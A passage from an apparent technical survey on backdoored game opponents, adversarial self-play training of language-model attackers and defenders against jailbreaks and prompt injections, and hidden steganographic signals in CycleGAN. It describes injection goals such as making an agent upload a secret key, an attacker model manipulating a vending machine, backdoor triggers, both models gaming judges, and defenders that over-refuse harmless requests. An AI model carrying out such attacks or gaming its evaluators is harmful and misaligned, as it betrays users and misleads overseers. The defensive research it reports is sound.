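Most of the damage therefore appears only when the tampering continues through training. This is probably because the victim's opponent keeps all its moves and learns to exploit the gaps. Kujur didn't test tampering that stops before play, so it isn't clear how much damage would remain once the victim got its moves back. The paper also reports that self-play makes the attack more damaging than training against a fixed opponent does, but the evidence is weak because the rewards were −0.975 and −0.841, with a margin of error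 of 0.36 on the second.

The damage from an attack depends more on which moves it removes than on how many. With the same number of altered situations, the victim lost more than twice as much under the learned attack as under random removal (−2.32 against −1.03). Even an attacker who couldn't see the victim's private card reduced the victim's reward to −1.71.

Randomly removing moves during training as a defence improved the average result from −2.45 to −1.82, though the margins of error overlap. Training with a set of random removal patterns didn't help. A more direct check would be to compare the list of legal moves the agent receives with one from a second, independent implementation of the rules. This would immediately reveal any missing moves, which the agent can't detect on its own.

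### Using outside opponents more safely

Some developers will still want outside opponents, for variety or to save training time. As an easy first check, they can look at what comes with the network. Liu and colleagues concede that their opponent needs extra code to keep track of rewards and switch between behaviours, so a developer who accepts only plain network weights would block it. That might not block a later version, since Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary LSTM to imitate an explicit rule.

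Mixing suppliers sounds like a good way to dilute the attack, but it may do little. In the Pong example, suppose that a share $m$ of all the triggers the victim sees come from the malicious opponent, and that nobody rewards freezing after the rest. Freezing then beats playing on if

$$0.9m - 0.4(1 - m) > 0.2$$

which holds when $m$ is above about 46%. What counts is the share of triggers, not the share of opponents. Honest opponents rarely stand still for four steps, so even if nine out of ten suppliers are honest, nearly all the triggers could come from the tenth. The victim would see fewer triggers overall, but that may not help much either. In Pong with a CNN, lowering the trigger chance from 3% to 1% reduced trigger success only from 34.4% to 33.4%.

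Liu and colleagues write that training against diverse opponents doesn't stop the attack, but neither of the experiments they cite tests a mixture of suppliers directly. In one, the victim plays normal opponents only after the backdoor is in place. The other is a four-player game with one attacker, where 42.1% of triggers succeeded against a single victim.

The calculation suggests a better use of trusted opponents: have them make likely trigger moves themselves, without losing on purpose afterwards. Once more than about 54% of the triggers go unrewarded, freezing no longer pays in the example. Nobody has tested this on SCAB, and the developer would have to guess the trigger. Repeated moves are a sensible place to start. In Liu and colleagues' tests with three-move triggers in Pong, repeating one move succeeded 40–65% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the mixed sequences they list. (The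 paper gives both 39.7% and 67.3% for one combination of trigger and response, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

A developer can also look for opponents that suddenly play much worse after one particular exchange of moves. Losing alone isn't suspicious, since weak opponents lose often. The developer can test for this sudden drop before training begins by playing the opponent against a simple scripted agent.

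In Pong, the only effective moves are up, down and staying put, so there are 81 possible four-step responses. An agent that moves at random would give the right one after about one trigger in 81. With a 3% trigger chance, that would happen roughly once every 3,000 steps, and a full game between trained agents lasts about 5,200 steps. An agent that tries only repeated moves would find the right response much sooner. The attacker could slow the test by using fewer triggers or a longer response, but Liu and colleagues found that longer responses are also harder for the victim to learn.

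Liu and colleagues tested only one defence, retraining on clean games. They trained the Surround LSTM for another 128,000 steps against normal players. Trigger success fell from 83.2% to 69.5%. With triggers in 30% of steps, the victim's return rose from 0.7 to 3.1, still far below the 9.4 it earned without triggers.

Wang and colleagues had similar results with BackdooRL. Retraining raised the victim's win rate under attack in three of the four contests, for example from 23.8% to 39.0% for ants, but in the humanoid Run to Goal it fell from 9.9% to 5.0%. Another 500 rounds of training changed almost nothing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the victim can't unlearn its response to the trigger because the trigger hardly ever appears in normal games. If so, the retraining games need to include the trigger or something close to it. PolicyCleanse's repair step provides this when its search succeeds.

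## Training a language model attacker and defender together

Developers training a game agent can download opponents for it, but those training a language model to resist attacks usually train the attacker too, so no outside supplier can plant a backdoor through the attacker. Outside material can still enter through the tasks, as in the poisoned task pools of self-improving agents. Much can also go wrong without an outsider, and a successful run produces a model that is good at breaking other models.

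Developers use this training against two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with something harmful that it should refuse. A prompt injection gets a model to follow instructions from someone who has no authority to give them. OpenAI distinguishes direct injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's rules, from indirect ones, in which the instructions are in material that the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a file. For example, an email might get an assistant summarizing an inbox to forward private messages to a stranger.

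### One round of training

OpenAI's attacker model, GPT-Red, trains on indirect injections roughly as follows:

1. **Choose a task.** The training system picks a task, such as answering a question with a web search, and a defender to carry it out. It also picks a place where an outsider could plant text, such as one search result, and a goal, such as making the defender upload a secret key.
2. **Write the attack.** GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises. It then submits a final version, and the system discards the trial runs.
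3. **Check it.** Programs and other language models check that the attack keeps to the rules, for example on format and length. An invalid attack earns 0.
4. **Run the defender.** The system inserts the attack and lets the defender continue with its task.
5. **Score both models.** The attacker earns a reward if it reached its goal, and the defender if it ignored the attack and finished the original task.
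6. **Update both models** by reinforcement learning.

GPT-Red is allowed to change one tool's output or a few unimportant files, but not the user's settings. In other ways it has more access than most real attackers. After a trial run, it sometimes receives the defender's full record of the run, and often the probabilities the defender assigned to each token.

Bullwinkel and colleagues do the last step with an algorithm called GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward $r_g$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

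$$\hat{A}_g = \frac{r_g - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If one of four attacks succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The successful attack gets a value of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, so the update makes attacks like the successful one more likely. If all four fail, every value is 0 and the attacker learns nothing.

*Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that an attacker that fails every time against a leading model gets no learning signal, so it trains the attacker against a series of increasingly robust targets instead. The choice of intermediate targets was critical. *CoER* (2026) starts the attacker on successful attacks written by two stronger models. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), developers can also start the attacker from a copy of the defender, which avoids the need for a stronger outside model.

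### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* introduced a jailbreak version of this loop called Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both sides. The model first acts as the attacker, rewriting a harmful or harmless request while keeping its intent, and then answers the rewritten request as the defender. In both roles, it can reason in private before it writes. A separate judge model decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.

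The defender gains one reward for a harmless answer and another for refusing exactly when it should, and loses the same amounts otherwise. If both are set to 1, the scores are:

| Prompt | Answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Helpful | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

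The game is zero-sum apart from two small extra rewards, one for correct formatting and one for preserving the original request's intent.

The Self-RedTeam researchers proved a theorem about a simplified version without these extras. A reward $r$ is −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one, including a plain refusal. The defender $\pi_D$ maximizes the average reward and the attacker $\pi_A$ minimizes it. At a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt $y$ is then safe:

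$$r(y, \pi_D^*(y)) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } y$$

To prove this, suppose the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's average reward at −1, so at equilibrium the average can't be higher than −1. But a defender that refused everything would get at least 0, so the defender would gain by switching, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

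This theorem's guarantee may not hold in real training. The researchers point out that the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't promise that training will reach one, and gradient-based training can circle an equilibrium without settling. "Safe" also means only that the judge rates a response as safe. Finally, the extra rewards break the zero-sum structure, although the researchers argue that these rewards act like constraints on each player and that strong enough penalties keep the error small.

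The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but language models usually sample their answers at random. For a defender that samples, the argument limits only the average reward. Suppose a defender answers some prompt well 90% of the time, for a reward of 0.5, and dangerously 10% of the time. Its average reward is 0.35, which is above 0, so an equilibrium can include this defender as long as the attacker has a better prompt to send.

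Self-RedTeam's defenders became safer but still often gave harmful answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B and tested it on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests. The share of prompts that drew a harmful answer was 74.2% for the original model, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play. On another set of jailbreaks, self-play did no better than training on fixed attacks (10.6% against 10.4%). X-Teaming, an attack that plans over several messages and adapts to the replies, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76% before training.

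### Two models with different goals

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) object to both the shared model and the zero-sum reward. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender. And if the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a proper refusal nor a helpful answer.

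AdvGame trains two separate models, an attacker and a defender. The attacker gets more reward the more fully the defender complies with a harmful request, or the more clearly it declines a harmless one. The attacker therefore has to make harmful requests look harmless and harmless ones look harmful, and it gets little reward for gibberish. A judge compares two outputs and picks the better one instead of scoring each. The outputs come from a running average of recent versions of each model, which smooths out sudden changes.

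Bullwinkel and colleagues also use two models, which they train alternately for ten steps at a time. The attacker first trains alone, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones and the defender would otherwise quickly dominate. The defender's turns also include harmless requests.

All three methods have been tried on the same defender, Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on three collections of jailbreak prompts (lower is better) and how often the model answered harmless requests that look suspicious.

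| Tested by | Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | Original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 100% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 98.4% |
| | AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Original | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% |
| | Trained against a 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
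| | Trained against a 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% |

The two groups used different judges and got very different scores for the original model, so only rows from the same group are comparable. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied the figures for the other two methods from Paulus and colleagues' paper and concluded that their own defender refuses fewer harmless requests on a test called XSTest. But the original model answered 95.6% of those requests in Bullwinkel and colleagues' evaluation and only 82.4% in the other. From these baselines, Bullwinkel and colleagues' defenders lost 0 and 2 percentage points and AdvGame's lost 1.2, so they hardly differ.

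AdvGame's large lead over Self-RedTeam could have causes other than its separate models and different reward. Paulus and colleagues also trained a version closer to Self-RedTeam, with two models and the new reward but with GRPO and individual scores. Attacks on it succeeded 22.3% of the time on WildJailbreak and 14.9% on HarmBench, so most of AdvGame's advantage on HarmBench came from changes other than the separate models and reward. Removing the running average from AdvGame raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 49.5%. AdvGame also used far more computation, with up to 48 hours on 16 processors, compared with two to four hours on four processors of the same type for Self-RedTeam.

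Training against an attacker that kept improving helped the defender in this set-up too. When Paulus and colleagues trained their attacker only to produce the right format, not to get better at jailbreaking, the defender's WildJailbreak figure doubled to 16.6%, although its HarmBench figure hardly changed (5.1%).

The evidence for the attacker's head start is weaker. Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated their training three times with and without it. The average success rate on WildJailbreak was 21.8% with the head start and 32.1% without, but the runs without it varied widely (standard deviation 16.9 points). Updating the models in turns of one step instead of ten made almost no difference on this test (22.9%).

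### A pool of defenders

OpenAI built GPT-Red on a much larger scale. It started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained with about as much computation as the company uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a production model. Its opponents were a varied pool of defenders that were trained alongside it.

In a smaller experiment, OpenAI trained a defender against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model that wrote attacks from instructions, the same kind of model that could also test and revise its attacks, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. The defender improved fastest against the third, and it was also the most robust to direct injections kept out of training. OpenAI also trained an attacker against a defender that didn't change. The attacker became good at beating that defender but did worse against others.

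OpenAI's first self-play runs had only one defender, and the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. A pool of defenders makes this harder, because an attack that works on one may fail on another. When OpenAI trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and then tried the attacks made against each defender on the others, many no longer worked.

### Testing with GPT-Red and with other attacks

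In the best-known result, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts to attack GPT-5.6 succeeded. The test copied a 2025 indirect prompt injection competition, and GPT-5.6 ran without the extra safeguards that protect the released product. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, which made the test harder than replaying old prompts. But GPT-5.6 had already learned from GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red had never trained against GPT-5.6. The result shows that GPT-Red now rarely succeeds, but it doesn't measure how well an attacker newly trained against GPT-5.6 would do.

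GPT-5.6 did worse on material that OpenAI had kept out of its training. OpenAI trained it on the weaker half of a set of successful GPT-Red attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also excluded one dataset from each area of use, and all of agentic coding, from training. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks. A model can therefore resist nearly all of an attacker's average attempts and still fail often against the strongest ones. These figures don't predict failure rates in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose some of the attacks for their strength and scoring errors keep any model from reaching 100%.

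More reassuringly, GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 competition, after OpenAI corrected one scoring error. But people wrote those attacks for older models, so the test doesn't show what the same people would find with access to GPT-5.6. The attacks are also fairly weak compared with GPT-Red's. OpenAI found that against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and humans in 13%.

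Direct injections now succeed much less often than indirect ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) noted higher success rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the next generation, GPT-6 Astra, resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23%, an 18-fold drop in failures. Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems, ran 1,810 attacks from its own competitions against the model. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

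That is only a threefold drop, so some of the improvement on OpenAI's own test may be specific to GPT-Red. But the two tests measure different things, and Gray Swan's figures look higher partly because they count repeated tries. An attack with a 2% chance of success per attempt has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts. Gray Swan also tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, which could account for part of the gain. Its attacks dated from the first months of 2026, before Astra's release, so it didn't test what attackers could do after studying the new model.

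### Attacks that become too narrow

A narrow attacker can have a high success rate, so sorting its attacks by tactic is a better check for narrowness than success rate alone. In the Self-RedTeam experiments, an attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

Training both sides doesn't always stop the attacker from narrowing its range of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker did narrow, and they suggest this is why their defender still failed on about a quarter of the DAN jailbreaks, which differ in style from the attacks it trained on. They tried two remedies that encourage more varied wording. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the main strategy unchanged. Varied wording probably did little because an attacker can phrase the same trick in many ways.

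Rewarding the attacker for new strategies addresses the problem more directly. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) extracts the strategy from each attack, adds it to a running dictionary, and rewards the attacker for diversity. A developer can combine this with a pool of defenders, as OpenAI did.

The models may also forget how to handle old opponents, as game agents do when they cycle. *CoER* therefore trains each side against past as well as current opponents. OpenAI checked for forgetting by matching attackers and defenders saved at different stages of training. Later attackers did better against nearly every version of the defender, which is good evidence against a simple cycle. But all these versions came from the same run, so testing still requires a separate attacker. For GPT-6 Astra's jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half of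 the fixed prompts from an attacker that had produced none of the training data.

### Defenders that refuse too much

To discourage blanket refusals, all three research methods include harmless requests in training, and OpenAI's defenders receive a reward only if they complete the original task. These measures don't fully prevent such refusals. In the table above, the stronger attacker made Bullwinkel and colleagues' defender safer but lowered the share of harmless requests it answered from 95.6% to 88.8%.

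Results also depend on the model. AdvGame hardly changed how often Qwen answered harmless requests, but it reduced the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 98.8% to 69.9%. On XSTest, Llama's share rose from 84.4% to 88.0%, so testing on XSTest alone would have missed the drop. Developers should test with more than one set of harmless requests, preferably including some from the product's own users.

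Private reasoning helped Self-RedTeam's defenders distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Llama-3.1-8B answered 93.6% of harmless WildJailbreak requests with private reasoning and 52.8% without it. Training can also make a model worse at ordinary conversation. In one version of Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-14B's score on a test of general chat quality fell from 36.9 to 21.0. With ordinary question-and-answer examples mixed into the training, it scored 38.1.

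### Invalid attacks and judges that either side can exploit

An attacker is rewarded according to a score, which it can sometimes raise most easily without making a real attack. OpenAI's attackers often exploited ambiguous rules. For example, if a developer's instructions forbid special symbols and the scoring program counts Chinese characters as symbols, the attacker can get the defender marked as failing just by asking for an answer in Chinese. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker sometimes answered the harmful request itself instead of writing a prompt for the defender.

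The usual remedy is to check each attack before scoring it. OpenAI gives invalid attacks no reward, and its jailbreak training rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation. Paulus and colleagues have a judge check that the rewritten request keeps its original meaning. An attack that changes the meaning can't win against one that keeps it, and the defender's answers don't count either way. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the attacker's prompt score to 0 when the prompt contains code blocks, headings or numbered lists. That rule is easy to apply but would also penalize some genuine attacks. Reading a sample of the highest-scoring attacks is a good way to find cases these checks miss.

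The defender can exploit the judge too. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the defender no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its answer to an English request are non-Latin, because switching languages could confuse the judge.

The typical sign of an exploited judge is rising scores during training alongside worse results on separate tests. This happened when Paulus and colleagues had their judge score answers one at a time instead of comparing pairs. The training curves looked better for both models, but the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. They conclude that comparisons are harder to exploit, though they don't claim this always holds. A better scoring model might also help.

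Another safeguard is to train with one judge and test with a different one. Self-RedTeam trained one version of its defender with a judge from a different model family and tested it with the usual judge. This version did better than the original on 8 of 11 measures, which suggests that the improvement didn't come only from exploiting one judge.

Their results still changed when others tested the method. They reported that attack success on the DAN jailbreaks fell from 39.0% to 22.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. Paulus and colleagues tested a copy supplied by the researchers and found 36.3% both before and after training. They asked GPT-4o whether the answers were harmful, rather than whether they were refusals. The copy or the test settings may also have differed, so this doesn't prove that the first judge was wrong, but it is a good reason not to rely on one judge or one definition of failure.

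### Keeping the attacker secure

A trained attacker is useful to anyone who wants to break a model. GPT-Red could break nearly every OpenAI model up to GPT-5.5, and someone who stole its weights would gain that ability without paying for the very expensive training run. It can also prepare an attack without direct access to the target. OpenAI had GPT-Red practise on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in its office, then attack the real one. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new product worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order.

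Smaller attackers are also dangerous. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against GPT-4.1, and it succeeded on 82–93% of requests against three models it had never trained on. Against GPT-4.1, the trained attacker succeeded on 91% of HarmBench requests in conversations of several messages, compared with 55% for a version of the same 14-billion-parameter model that only had its safety training removed.

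OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company and separate from the models it releases. Paulus and colleagues recommend controlling the attack prompts and training records as well as the attacker's weights, and using them only for authorized testing. The prompts need protection even after the newest model has learned to resist them, because they may still work on older models that customers use.

Secrecy offers limited protection, because Paulus and colleagues have published their training code and a run takes at most two days on 16 processors. It protects a large attacker like GPT-Red better than it protects the training method. When one model is both attacker and defender, as in Self-RedTeam, anyone who receives the defender's weights also receives the attacker.

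## Looking for hidden signals between cooperating networks

Some adversarial systems also contain networks that are trained to help each other. These networks can learn to exchange information in a form that people don't notice, which makes training look more successful than it is and gives an attacker something to tamper with. The best-studied case is CycleGAN, which converts one type of picture into another, such as aerial photos into maps.

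### Two generators and a cycle loss

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two types of picture without matching pairs. For example, the developer needs only a collection of photos and a separate collection of maps. One generator, $F$, turns photos into maps, and another, $G$, turns maps into photos. Each trains against its own discriminator, which compares its output with real pictures of that type.

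The discriminators can't ensure that a map matches its photo. If $F$ turned a photo of a harbour into a realistic map of some other town, the map would still get a high score. CycleGAN therefore adds a cycle loss, which measures how much a picture has changed after passing through both generators:

$$L_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_x \|G(F(x)) - x\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_y \|F(G(y)) - y\|_1$$

Here $x$ is a photo, $y$ is a map, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences between pixels. Both generators train to lower this loss, so they cooperate with each other while competing with the discriminators. In the original experiments, the cycle loss had ten times the weight of each adversarial loss.

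A map contains much less information than a photo. A grey block on a map could stand for a white roof, a red roof or a roof covered in solar panels, but the cycle loss penalizes every pixel that $G$ gets wrong.

### A photo inside a map

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photos and 1,000 maps. One test photo showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map was solid grey at that spot, but the photo that $G$ reconstructed from the map had the dots in exactly the same places.

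$G$ receives only the map, so the map had to contain the information about the dots. When Chu and colleagues amplified the local contrast, areas of the generated map that had looked empty showed a fine texture, unlike those of a real map. If such a texture stores one extra bit in each of the three colour values of every pixel, a 256-by-256 map can hold about 25 kilobytes, enough for a decent compressed copy of the photo.

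(Hiding information in a picture is called steganography. Training favours it here because a faint texture lowers the cycle loss without lowering the discriminator's score.)

To find out where the information was, Chu and colleagues added random noise $z$ to the map and measured how much the reconstruction changed:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x,z} \|G(F(x) + z) - G(F(x))\|_1$$

Noise of only 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, brought $V$ close to its maximum. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction, but smooth noise, which changes gradually across the picture, did little damage. $G$ was therefore getting most of the detail from faint differences between neighbouring pixels rather than from the visible roads and blocks.

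They also edited a tree onto a grass field in two different places, giving two altered photos, $x'$ and $x''$. Each tree changed the map slightly, by $\Delta' = F(x') - F(x)$ and $\Delta'' = F(x'') - F(x)$. When they added both changes to the original map, the reconstruction contained both trees. For such small changes, $G$ is nearly linear:

$$G(F(x) + \Delta' + \Delta'') \approx G(F(x)) + J\Delta' + J\Delta''$$

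where $J$ is the matrix of $G$'s derivatives at $F(x)$. The changes spread far beyond the spot where the tree stood, although $G$ could still reconstruct the tree without the distant pixels. Adding $\Delta'$ to a completely different map didn't reliably produce a tree.

A low cycle loss is therefore poor evidence that $F$ has learned to translate. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the model as meeting the cycle requirement without learning the intended transformation. In one street scene, a CycleGAN labelled a car as part building and part tree, and still reconstructed the car perfectly.

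### Altering or reading the signal

If $G$ turns faint changes into visible objects, anyone who can make the right faint changes controls what it draws. Chu and colleagues demonstrated this with an attack that needs $G$'s parameters:

1. Choose any map $y_0$ and any target photo $x^*$.
2. Run the map through $G$ and measure how far the result is from $x^*$.
3. Use the gradient to change the map's pixels slightly so that this distance shrinks, and repeat.

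The finished map looked the same as $y_0$, but $G$ turned it into the target photo. According to Chu and colleagues, this works with nearly any starting map, though they show pictures rather than a success rate. The change needed also got smaller as training went on. They explain that the cycle loss has the same form as the attacker's objective, so minimizing it trains $F$ to make such maps and $G$ to respond to them.

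Someone without the parameters might manage a cruder version if they have the original photo and can run $F$. They can edit a tree into a copy of the photo, run $F$ on both photos, subtract the original's map from the edited photo's map, and add the difference to the stored map.

Both attacks matter mainly when something depends on the reconstruction, and matter little to a developer who only wants maps and discards $G$ after training. Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Focus on Content not Noise*, generated microscope pictures of cell nuclei from drawn outlines, then used the reconstructed outlines as labels to train another network. An attacker could change those labels by making invisible alterations to the pictures before the reconstruction.

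The signal can also leak information. A company might publish maps believing they no longer contain the photos' private details, but anyone with $G$ could recover many of those details. A different network might even be enough. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Secrets Are Showing*, studied networks built to hide one picture inside another. They trained one such network in the usual way and applied its decoder to pictures made by ten others. On one dataset, a vision model given the decoder's output picked the right hidden picture from a large gallery on its first guess between 0.6% and 65% of the time, depending on which network had hidden it. They didn't test CycleGAN, so it isn't clear whether an unrelated decoder could recover details from its maps.

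### Adding noise or a second discriminator

Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, found hidden signals in CycleGAN and two other translation models, UNIT and MUNIT (they added a cycle loss to MUNIT, since the original has no explicit one). The signals appeared even when the task was to replace one computer-generated actor with another, where neither type of picture contains more information than the other. Bashkirova et al. tested two defences on CycleGAN.

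The first method adds random noise to the map during training, before $G$ receives it. A faint signal no longer gets through reliably, so the generators gain less from using one. Bashkirova and colleagues chose the smallest amount of noise that made details such as road texture disappear from the reconstruction, which was about 8 brightness levels for maps and street scenes.

The second adds a "guess" discriminator, which receives the original photo and its reconstruction in random order and has to tell which is which. An ordinary discriminator has a harder task because it never gets a real and a generated picture of the same scene. But a perfect reconstruction from a hidden signal would fool the guess discriminator too, so it isn't obvious why adding one should discourage hiding. Part of the effect may come from the lower weight of the cycle loss, which Bashkirova and colleagues also cut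 from 10 to between 1 and 2 in these runs.

They used two measures of hiding. For the honesty gap, they replace every pixel of the generated map with the nearest colour that real maps use, which wipes out faint textures, and record how much the reconstruction error rises:

$$\text{RH} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( \|G(\lfloor F(x_i) \rfloor) - x_i\| - \|G(F(x_i)) - x_i\| \Big)$$

where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ is the rounding to legitimate colours. A gap near 0 means that $G$ didn't need the faint texture. Noise sensitivity is the change in the reconstruction after adding noise to the map, totalled over noise levels from 0 to about 25 brightness levels. Accuracy in the table is the average over classes, such as road or building, of the share of pixels that $F$ labels correctly.

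| Task | Training | Accuracy | Honesty gap | Noise sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes to labels | Original CycleGAN | 23% | 27.4 | 446.9 |
| | With noise | 24% | 9.2 | 94.2 |
| | With guess discriminator | 24% | 11.4 | 212.6 |
| | With both | 24% | 6.1 | 150.6 |
| Aerial photos to maps | Original CycleGAN | 23% | 21.8 | 251.2 |
| | With noise | 24% | 12.3 | 222.2 |
| | With guess discriminator | 24% | 7.5 | 235.4 |
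| | With both | 25% | −0.45 | 238.3 |

Neither defence made the translations worse, and adding noise lowered the translation error for the actors from 32.6 to 22.2. However, the reconstructions lose details that aren't visible in the map. The defences are meant to do this, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants faithful reconstructions.

The two measures sometimes give conflicting results. With both defences, the honesty gap for aerial photos disappeared, but noise sensitivity fell by only 5%. UNIT had a gap of just 6.4 on street scenes, even though it was very sensitive to noise (361.5) and labelled only 8% of pixels correctly. One of the paper's reviewers at NeurIPS (2019) called the measures "quite ad-hoc", though sensible, and pointed out that training with noise should directly improve a score for noise sensitivity. Another noted that the paper doesn't compare its defences with any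 existing method.

For security, the main gap is that Bashkirova and colleagues tested random noise and colour rounding but didn't repeat Chu and colleagues' attack. A generator that tolerates random noise may still respond to a change designed for it.

### Filters, rounding and a separate channel

Another approach is to remove the fine detail before $G$ receives the picture. Porav, Musat and Newman (2019), in *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, put a denoising network between the two generators. Utz and colleagues used a filter that takes less computation and deletes the highest 50% of the picture's frequencies. They apply it only when computing the cycle loss, so the discriminator still receives the unfiltered picture.

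In an extreme case of hiding, their unprotected CycleGAN had produced a picture with one visible nucleus, from which the other generator reconstructed an almost complete set of outlines. They compared the defences by training a network on the generated pictures and reconstructed outlines, then testing it on real microscope pictures. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of nuclei found. A detection counts as correct only if its overlap with the true nucleus reaches the threshold.

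| Defence | FID (lower is better) | F1, 50% overlap | F1, 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110.1 | 68.6 ± 4 | 43.3 ± 4 |
| Frequency filter | 96.4 | 74.0 ± 1 | 67.4 ± 1 |
| Denoising network | 101.3 | 74.7 ± 2 | 62.4 ± 7 |
| Added noise | 104.9 | 50.3 ± 37 | 44.5 ± 36 |

Added noise seemed to remove the hidden signal, but it made training unstable, and results varied enormously across the three runs. The denoising network left some of the signal in place, since the reconstructed outlines still included nuclei that weren't in the picture. The frequency filter did well at both removing the signal and keeping training stable, although Utz and colleagues judged by eye whether any signal remained. On a second, simpler dataset, the networks hid less to begin with, and the filter raised the F1 score at 50% overlap only from 92.1 to 94.1.

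Rounding is another option. In *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022) trained a system that labels street scenes and then reconstructs them. The first generator outputs 20 numbers for every pixel, one per class. Rounding each number to one of four levels raised the labelling score (the average overlap between predicted and true areas) from 39.4% to 45.1%, while random noise raised it to at most 42.1%. Rounding to two levels reduced the score to 7.7%.

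The reconstructions were almost as good as before (25.30 decibels against 25.37), so the hidden signal may remain, although they take the improvement as a sign that it is gone. Twenty numbers with four levels each can carry 40 bits per pixel and an ordinary colour photo has 24, so the rounding left more than enough room for a hidden copy, as long as the generator encoded it in larger steps.

Chu and colleagues suggested giving the networks an open way to pass the information, such as a fourth colour channel. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach. When the system translates a map into a photo, an extra network picks out features that have no counterpart in photos, such as place names. The system passes these features directly to the other generator and adds noise to the photo to destroy any hidden copy.

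Wu and colleagues designed StegoGAN to stop generators from adding features that aren't in the original image. In one test, they trained on healthy brain scans of one type and scans of another type, 60% of which showed tumours. An ordinary CycleGAN learned to add tumours to healthy brains because tumours were common in the scans used to train its discriminator. StegoGAN cut the share of falsely marked pixels from 21.9 to 1.1 per 10,000. However, it needs careful tuning, and they didn't test whether an attacker could still control the output with faint changes.

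### Newer translation models

Hardly anyone seems to have looked for hidden signals in the diffusion models that now do much of this work. Wu and colleagues say their method could be adapted to diffusion models with a cycle loss, but leave this to future research. *CycleDiff* (2025) describes one such model, which trains its translators with both a cycle loss and an adversarial loss. The cycle loss creates the same incentive to hide information, but that doesn't prove the model does so. Results from CycleGAN may not carry over, because a diffusion model's many noisy steps could destroy a faint signal or provide more places to encode one. Developers who use a cycle loss in a newer model should therefore run their own tests.

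### Testing for a hidden signal

The basic test is to disturb the intermediate picture slightly and find out whether the reconstruction suffers more than it should. For a system that turns photos into maps and back, it could go like this:

1. Run some photos from outside the training set through both generators and keep the maps and reconstructions.
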